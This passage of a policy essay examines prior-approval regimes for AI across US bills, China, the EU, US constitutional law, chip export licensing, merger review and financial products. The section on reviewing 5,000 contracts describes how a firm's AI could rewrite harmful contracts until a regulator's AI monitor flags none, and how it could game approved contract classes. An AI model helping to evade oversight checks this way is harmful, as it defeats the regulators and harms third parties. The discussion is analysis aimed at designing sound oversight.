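Senate majority leader John Thune, Republican senator Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill with a similar default. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a duty to design models to prevent catastrophic risks, a government power to block certain models and a right to challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. That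 would put part of the burden of proof on the developer, but only once the secretary asked. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. Its harm thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but the Commerce Department could not stop a release on its own. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* explains that the department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide. No other agency could suspend a model. The evidence would come largely from evaluators the developer could pay.

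The order of events matters most for open weights, because no ruling can bring them back once they are published. The FRONTIER Act lets officials stop a release first and argue about it afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would have let the developer publish the weights while officials were still preparing their case. Judges can issue temporary orders quickly, but only if the government learns of the danger in time. It might not, because the draft called for periodic evaluations rather than an approval before each release.

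In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. He has a point, since the draft would have taken away the export controls the government used in June without replacing them with an equally fast power. But Anthropic had just lost its two best models for 18 days, so it had good reason to want a judge involved. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the company promised to revise the draft after the criticism.

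OpenAI has asked for rules that sound stricter. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists the company's September requests, which include common testing protocols, incident reports and "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment". Alignment evaluations test whether a model pursues the goals that people gave it. Such a gate forbids release until the evaluation is complete, but it is prior approval only if an official decides whether the model passes. Altman opposed government approval in 2025, so OpenAI may mean a gate that developers operate themselves.

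### The December bills and a proposed ban

The MONITOR Act is the clearest American proposal for prior approval. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December 2026 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which advanced models need approval before release, and think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations to test the models.

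They consider the SAFE AI Act even stronger. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines the bill, which two Democrats and a Republican wrote. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, closing a gap in regimes that cover only release. CAISI could also make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow and keep people meaningfully involved, so it could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

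Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. The delay would give officials time to write standards and hire evaluators, but it would also leave the permissive default in place while developers release several more generations of models.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would immediately ban superintelligence outright and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

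The bill's effect would depend almost entirely on its definition of superintelligence, which covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court that read this literally might find that it covers models already on sale, which would then have no route to approval. Another weakness is that the pause ends only when the agency is ready, so a legislature that underfunded the agency could turn the pause into a permanent ban, as New Zealand's parliament did with psychoactive products by ruling out the only available tests.

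American states have not adopted approval regimes either. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California came closest to a stricter rule in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Even that bill left developers to judge the risk, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

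### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and an "algorithm filing" from any company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people, which covers most chatbots. In practice, the filing works as an approval, because companies keep a service closed to the public until the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, adds it to a list. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, after receiving clearance.

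The regulator had cleared 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Companies that build an app on an already cleared model usually need only register with a local office. This resembles the shortcut for medical devices that are equivalent to an earlier device, though the app runs on the cleared model itself rather than on a similar one.

A 2024 technical standard sets out the tests in unusual detail. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those on a list of harmless ones. Few Western proposals include such a limit on false refusals.

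Numerical pass marks give applicants the clarity that Anthropic found missing in June, but these particular marks suit censorship better than preventing catastrophe. A government may tolerate a chatbot that occasionally makes an embarrassing political remark, but it could hardly tolerate one that gave one attacker in twenty working instructions for a biological weapon.

The regime also covers only services for the Chinese public. A company can train a model and use it internally without clearance, so the regime would not address the dangers that the SAFE AI Act was meant to prevent. But a government can forbid chatbots by default and still end up with hundreds of them, as China has. Nobody outside the regulator knows how many services it turned away, or how many companies never applied.

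### Self-assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, forbids companies from selling a high-risk AI system until it has gone through a conformity assessment. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. For most of them, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. It doesn't need an official's consent, which Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal would have required.

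Outside certifiers have a larger role for some biometric systems and for products that already needed outside certification under product law, as many medical devices do. A provider can appeal a certifier's decision. A provider can also conclude that a system meant for a listed use is not high-risk because it does not pose a significant risk. It must document that conclusion, much as an American food company does when it declares its own ingredient safe.

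These rules were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

General-purpose models follow separate rules, which began to apply in August 2025. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ operations in training, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It must then test the model, reduce any serious risks and report incidents, but it can release the model without waiting for an answer. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model, so the European default for frontier models is standard setting in Huber's sense.

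The Act requires prior approval in one area, the testing of certain high-risk systems on people in real conditions before the systems are ready for sale. A company must send its test plan to a national authority. If the authority hasn't answered within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. Drug trials in the United States can likewise begin after 30 days if the regulator hasn't objected.

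### The constitutional objection in the United States

An American licensing requirement for releasing AI models would face a problem that drug approval never did, because courts are very suspicious of prior restraints. These are government orders or licensing rules that block publication in advance. The Supreme Court has held that there is a heavy presumption against any prior restraint of expression. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

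Whether this protects AI developers depends on whether publishing a model is speech. In the closest precedent, from the 1990s, the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour. It reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no court review. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that source code can be protected speech.

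A developer would find it harder to win a case over model weights. People can read Bernstein's program, but they learn little from reading billions of numbers, and the 1999 ruling covered only source code. Courts have also allowed restrictions on code because of what it does. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for copying DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted the program's function rather than any idea it expressed. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access has an even weaker claim to be publishing them, though it could argue that the model's answers are speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

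The objection is therefore strongest against a licence to publish open weights, which is also the release that nobody can undo, and weakest against rules on security, training and internal use, which don't involve publishing. The government can sometimes win even when the restricted material is clearly speech. In 1979 a judge barred a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The order lasted about six months, until similar material appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case.

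If weights count as speech, a licensing law would need unusual safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made cinemas submit every film to a board of censors. It held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and must either grant the licence or go to court within a short fixed time, and that a judge must then rule promptly. Drug approval depends largely on the opposite rules, since the FDA can refuse a drug for lack of evidence and can keep it off the market by not answering.

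Anthropic's draft comes closest to those conditions because the government must persuade a judge before it stops anything. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the government but allows up to 45 days before an ordinary challenge can reach a court, although developers could argue sooner that the law itself is unconstitutional. The MONITOR Act would be the most vulnerable to a legal challenge. If courts treated it as a rule about speech, it would probably need a short deadline for the government to either sue or allow the model's release.

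## Whether prior approval can govern people and firms that wield capable AI

Most AI laws and bills focus on the companies that develop models. A hedge fund, a landlord or a ministry can still ask an approved model for something harmful, and an obedient model will usually help unless the request triggers its safeguards. A legislature that wanted to govern these users through prior approval would first have to decide what they need approval for.

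### Inputs, tools, holders and acts

A prior-approval regime could license an input AI needs, the AI tool itself, the person or firm that holds the tool, or each act the holder carries out with it.

| What needs a licence | Example | What the approver can prevent | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input | Advanced chips for overseas data centres | Large-scale computing by buyers it distrusts | What approved buyers do with the chips |
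| The tool | A frontier model before release | Release of a model with dangerous abilities | Harmful uses of ordinary abilities |
| The holder | A bank, a pilot or a data-centre operator | Use by people with a bad record or poor security | Later decisions by people with a good record |
| The act | A merger or a new financial product | That particular act | Acts outside the legal definition |

Most proposals for licensing AI would license the tool. An approver can test whether a model helps people make nerve agents and refuse it if it does. But it can hardly refuse a model for being good at contracts or tax law, because people buy models for those abilities. A landlord might ask an approved model for every lawful way to get long-standing tenants to leave, and the tenants might ask the same model how to stay. The model would be doing its job properly for both sides, so testing it would reveal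 no fault. The harm would come from the landlord's goal, which the landlord chose after the model was approved.

A developer could train its model to refuse such requests. But Liu and colleagues found that models that refuse a blunt request for loopholes seldom refuse to maximise a score. A model that never helped one person against another would also be useless to a lawyer. And the developer would be deciding, without any public process, which purposes are acceptable. Prescription drugs raise a milder version of the problem. An approved drug can do harm if the wrong person gets it, but a licensed doctor usually decides who does.

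Licensing the holder lets the approver better judge the holder's purposes, because it can look at how an applicant has behaved and revoke the licence later. But past behaviour is weaker evidence than usual here. A small firm may have a clean record because it could never afford to look for loopholes, and a capable AI removes that obstacle. And because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, a legislature would have to limit the licence requirement to heavy users or risky trades.

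Only approval of the act puts the holder's plan in front of an official. It also produces by far the most applications.

### Chips in overseas data centres

The most developed US licensing regime for AI controls an input, advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted their export to China since October 2022. For years the rules did not cover renting, so a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could rent time on the same chip in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its export rules did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

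A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of the gap. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or about 760 Nvidia H200 chips.

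The rule addresses two obvious workarounds. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading the work over several networked buildings. An operator that imports chips for a permitted use and later switches them to a restricted one needs a licence for the switch, even if it had no part in the original sale.

But someone still has to decide which data centres are linked, and an exporter's duty depends on what it knows. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster was advising operators to assess whether officials might add their sites together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary compliance advice, but a firm with a capable AI could get it for every possible arrangement of its buildings, customers and subsidiaries.

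BIS can also make the regime stricter or looser without changing what needs a licence. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of the H200 and less advanced chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

The bureau has also experimented with licensing the holder. *New BIS License Types* describes a status that let a data-centre owner build in most of the world under a single authorisation, after an intensive application process. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, required applicants to have good security, a record of obeying export law or a credible plan to do so, and no ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies. The status was part of a January 2025 framework that BIS declined to enforce and mostly rescinded in November 2026. The rescission also removed the export category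 for AI model weights.

Chip licences can slow a company that wants to train a frontier model. But they do little to restrain a person or firm that only wants clever legal advice, because drafting thousands of contracts takes far less computing power than 760 chips provide.

### Clearing a merger before it closes

Merger review examines individual acts. Before 1976, American companies often completed a merger before officials had time to study it, and courts were reluctant to break up the merged company. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act now requires the parties to most large deals to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. An agency can issue a "second request" for documents. The companies must then supply them and usually wait another 30 days.

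If the agency still does nothing, the deal can close. To stop a deal, the agency has to show that it would harm competition, and the agency can lose. In 2025 a court ruled against the FTC's attempt to block the purchase of Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices, although the lawsuit had prompted the buyer to sell part of a competing business. The scheme therefore requires firms to notify the agency and wait, but not to get its approval.

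This lets two agencies handle many acts. The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 2,006 reported transactions, and the agencies could issue a second request in 1,944 of them. They opened an initial investigation into 9.7% of those 1,944 and issued second requests in 41, or about one in 47. They took enforcement action against 18 deals that year, including two that did not have to be reported.

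Such light screening is reasonable for mergers, since most of them are harmless and competition law still applies after a deal closes. It would be riskier for acts that nobody can undo. Outsiders find it hard to tell how well the agencies choose. Akin Gump's *Agency Time Report* (2026) criticizes the agencies for explaining only a fraction of the in-depth investigations they close. The agencies opened an average of more than 52 such investigations a year between 2021 and 2024, but in 2025 they announced 16 enforcement actions and published only two closing statements.

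### Approving new financial products

A proposal from finance is closer to the problem of AI-written loopholes. In *An FDA for Financial Innovation*, Posner and Weyl (2013) wanted to forbid firms from selling any new financial product until an agency had approved it. The agency would judge whether people were likely to use the product more for insurance or for gambling. A farmer who sells wheat at a fixed price before the harvest is insuring against a fall in price. Two strangers who bet on the price of wheat are gambling, because both take on a risk they didn't have before.

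The test adapts an old rule of insurance law, which Britain put into a statute in 1774. People can insure their own lives or houses, but not those of strangers in whom they have no financial interest.

Posner and Weyl's proposal was partly aimed at financial products designed to get around rules. In an earlier version (Posner and Weyl 2012), they described how banks had built products that met the criteria for a top credit rating without reducing the risks that mattered to investors. A regulator with a list of forbidden products would have had to add each new design after it appeared. Under their proposal, the bank would have had to explain what each product was for before selling it.

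They worked through several cases and concluded that such an agency would have approved futures contracts for wheat and other commodities. It would have rejected derivatives based on how much asset prices fluctuate or move together, because hardly anyone had such a risk to insure against until they started speculating on it.

Contracts that pay out according to a country's economic growth were hard to judge. Two economists had estimated that these contracts could benefit Americans by about $400 each by spreading risk. Another economist, Alp Simsek, estimated a loss of thousands of dollars each after allowing for people who disagree about future growth and would use the contracts to bet. Because both estimates were for the same contract, an approver could not have decided from its text alone and would have had to predict who would buy it and why.

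Such predictions can be far off. Posner and Weyl thought the agency would have approved derivatives based on house prices, expecting large benefits for homeowners. When an exchange introduced these derivatives in 2006, they attracted only $612 million in positions over the next year and a half.

Prior approval has a precedent in financial regulation. Before 2000, anyone who wanted to trade a new derivative on an American commodities exchange needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which asked whether the product had a legitimate "economic purpose". After Congress deregulated derivatives in 2000, the market in contracts traded outside exchanges grew from $95 trillion to $592 trillion in eight years. This growth is weak evidence that the old test had worked, because it happened outside exchanges, while the test covered contracts traded on them.

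Critics mostly doubted that the agency would recognise danger. Reason Foundation's *A Financial Products Agency is a Bad Idea* argued that few people understood the risk of subprime lending when it began to grow in 1998, so an agency would probably have missed it too. In *FDA for Financial Innovation*, the economist John Cochrane (2012) agreed that some financial products need regulation or even a ban. But he thought Posner and Weyl had completely missed the dangerous ones, and he saw this as a good argument against their agency. Loshin's *Insurance Law's Hapless Busybody* (2007) had already attacked the old insurance rule for creating perverse incentives of its own.

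The first objection is strong. An approver can refuse a product it doesn't understand, but it may not notice its own confusion when the product looks as familiar as a mortgage. CERF, a forecasting centre at California Lutheran University, pointed out that existing products would also have escaped review.

The agency's workload would have depended on whether a contract with one changed term counted as new, and updates to AI models raise the same difficulty.

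### Five thousand contracts and a hundred reviews

A capable AI would greatly increase the approver's workload. For example, a firm's AI might draft 5,000 novel contracts a year, 50 of which would harm people outside the firm, when the approver has only enough experts to review 100 properly.

The approver could review 100 contracts and refuse the rest. If it picked them at random, it would expect to find one harmful contract and block 4,851 harmless ones. In practice the firm would choose what to submit, and would probably send its most profitable contracts. This would reduce the firm's loss, but those contracts aren't necessarily the best for anyone else. Fees could pay for more reviewers, though the approver would need fifty times as many to read everything.

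The approver could instead use its 100 reviews to approve 100 classes of contract, much as agencies issue general permits. Any contract that fitted a class could then go ahead without review. But each class needs a definition, and the AI can check its drafts against the definitions with very little computation, which brings back the easy search that prior approval was supposed to prevent. If the AI rewrites each harmful contract in 50 independent ways, and each version has a 2% chance of fitting a class while still doing the harm, about 64% of the harmful contracts, or 32 of the 50, will have at least one version that qualifies.

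The approver could instead use its own AI. Say this AI flags 45 of the 50 harmful contracts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Officials could manage to read the roughly 95 flagged contracts, and only 5 harmful ones would get through. This is by far the best result of the three, but it depends on an AI that the firm may be able to study. If the firm has access to the same reviewing model, or a similar one, its own AI can keep rewriting the harmful contracts until none are flagged. The officials would then see about 50 harmless contracts and think the system was working.

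Officials could use their 50 spare reviews on contracts picked at random from those that had passed, which would give them about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 50 harmful ones. Those are decent odds if the firm also needs a licence to use the automated route and would lose it after one such discovery. Officials could also slip in contracts they know to be harmful and count how many the AI catches. They would still need people who can recognise a harmful contract without the AI's help, and an agency that automates most of its reviews may stop training such people.

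### Splitting a project into harmless steps

A principal can also divide one harmful plan into acts that each look innocent. Someone who wants to control most of a town's rental housing could buy it through thirty companies, each too small for its purchases to need clearance. Setting up and running thirty companies used to take a lot of lawyers and accountants, but a capable AI could do most of that work.

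Approvers can respond by adding related acts together, as the chip rule does for linked data centres. American merger law offers an example. In 2025 the medical device company Edwards wanted to buy JenaValve for $945 million. The FTC and DOJ report that Edwards had finished buying another company, JC Medical, a day before signing the JenaValve deal. JenaValve and JC Medical were the only two companies with trials under way for a device to treat a particular heart valve condition. Either purchase alone would have left two competitors. The FTC sued over the second purchase, a court blocked it while the case continued, and Edwards abandoned the deal.

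An approver could ask every applicant to disclose the larger plan and the person behind it, and withdraw all related approvals if the applicant lied. This works only if officials can trace the steps of the plan to that person. Edwards bought both companies openly, but someone who used false names, several AI providers and helpers who didn't know one another would be harder to catch. An official who saw only one step might have no reason to ask about the others.

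### Applicants who out-argue the reviewer

Approvers rely on evidence and arguments from applicants, and a capable AI may argue better than anyone the approver employs. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed political issues by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points on average, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, the AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

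The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People also found it hard to tell when their partner was making things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

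The participants were online volunteers whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so the results may exaggerate the danger to an expert official with months to decide. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

An approver can impose the same limits that removed the AI's advantage. It can refuse live conversations, cap the length of arguments and wait before deciding. It can also pay someone, perhaps with an equally capable AI, to argue against each application. It should cap only arguments, not data, because fifty pages about a new drug would leave out most of the evidence. Applicants would then try to put their arguments into the data, for instance by choosing which of a thousand analyses to include. The approver would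 therefore also need to agree on the analysis with them beforehand, as the FDA can do for drug trials.

### Evidence that a weaker approver can check

An approver could check the work of an applicant much cleverer than itself, because some evidence, such as a computer-checked proof, leaves no room for persuasion. The first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from 1995, was 129 pages long and took experts months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote 13 million lines of it in 11 days. That is too much for anyone to read carefully, but a program far simpler than Claude can accept or reject each step.

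The method also works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the programs won't crash or misuse memory when they start from one of 239 entry points, receive less than 64 megabytes of input and run on a simplified model of a computer.

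A proof covers only the properties that somebody has specified, and it assumes that whatever the program runs on works correctly. In *Who Watches the Watchers*, the blogger kirancodes ran many test inputs through a verified compression program and found a memory error in the Lean software that ran it. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that a formal model of a system can be correct and still make it very hard to prove anything about the system. An applicant who wanted to discourage further questions might submit such a model.

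An approver could require the firm with 5,000 contracts to prove, for each contract, that it never obliges the seller to pay out more than the seller has set aside. A computer could check all 5,000 proofs quickly, but not whether people will use a contract more for insurance than for gambling, because that depends on who buys it.

Proofs are even less help against loopholes. A contract that exploits one would still provably comply with the law's text. To rule it out, officials would have to specify the law's purpose precisely enough for a computer to check the contract against it. If they could do that, the legislature could have written the specification into the law.

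### Actors who never apply

Some people will ignore the approver, as British drug dealers did. Prior approval can still hinder them when their plans need help from someone who obeys the law. For example, courts could refuse to enforce unapproved contracts, and a bank that couldn't collect on such a contract would have little reason to sign it. Posner and Weyl note that courts have occasionally used an old rule against wagering to void financial products. Chip licences also work through intermediaries, because exporters have to consider who their buyers' customers are.

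None of this would stop someone who runs an open-weight model at home to write malware, because that person needs no contract and very few chips. Criminal law already prohibits the attack, so requiring approval for it would add nothing, and the police would still have to find the attacker.

Other principals will take their plans to a country with looser rules. An approver can respond by tying the requirement to something that is hard to move. In May, BIS (2026) issued guidance confirming that chips for a company with a Chinese parent need a licence even if the company operates outside China. In November, the bureau extended its licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on, but it exempted qualifying American-owned buyers.

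Merger agencies look at where a deal affects customers. The FTC and authorities in Britain, the European Union, Japan and South Korea all reviewed the $35 billion merger of the software companies Synopsys and Ansys. A company that wants to sell in all those places gains little by moving its headquarters.

This approach works when a government controls something the principal needs, such as American chips or European customers. It works less well for the firm with 5,000 contracts if the parties to each contract can choose the law of a country that approves everything for a fee. The firm's home country could refuse to recognise those contracts, but it would also be rejecting many ordinary ones, and its companies would complain.

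### When the government is the principal

The principal can also be a government, which may control the approver. BIS, for example, said in its announcement that the November chip rule was the work of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. An agency that takes such direction could hardly refuse the same officials permission to use AI against their opponents.

In theory, many governments are already forbidden to act without legal authority, under a rule like the one Mr Justice Laws applied to Somerset's stag hunting ban. But legislatures grant authority in broad terms and rarely repeal old powers. An obedient AI could search the whole statute book for such powers, just as a firm's AI would search for loopholes. American officials used one such power, export law, to take Anthropic's two models offline in June 2026. There is no sign that they used AI to find it, but a government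 with such a tool could look for other powers every day.

Obedient AI would also remove a practical check on governments. They have needed thousands of people to watch, arrest or deceive their citizens, and some of those people have refused or talked to journalists. An obedient AI won't do either. Developers could train models to refuse such work, but then a few companies would decide what governments can do. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar worry about persuasion. Whoever controls the best systems could tilt a political contest by choosing which positions the systems will argue for.

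Search warrants show how prior approval can bind a state. A minister issued the warrant in *Entick v Carrington*, but police in many countries now have to persuade a judge before they search. A legislature could extend this to AI by forbidding agencies to use it for surveillance, policing or military force without consent from a court or another body that ministers can't dismiss. It could also require agencies to record their instructions to the AI and give outside auditors access to the records.

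Independent approval doesn't guarantee close scrutiny. The American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents granted more than 99% of the government's requests in its first three decades. It usually heard only the government's side, in secret. This may be partly because officials prepared their requests carefully or withdrew weak ones, but outsiders couldn't tell. An opponent with security clearance, paid to argue against each request, would make approval harder to get.

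Even a good approval body can restrain a government's use of AI only if the government is willing to obey it. Police can enforce a refusal against a firm, but they take orders from the government. Judges and legislators therefore have the best chance of enforcing these limits before the government relies on AI in place of officials who might refuse an unlawful order.
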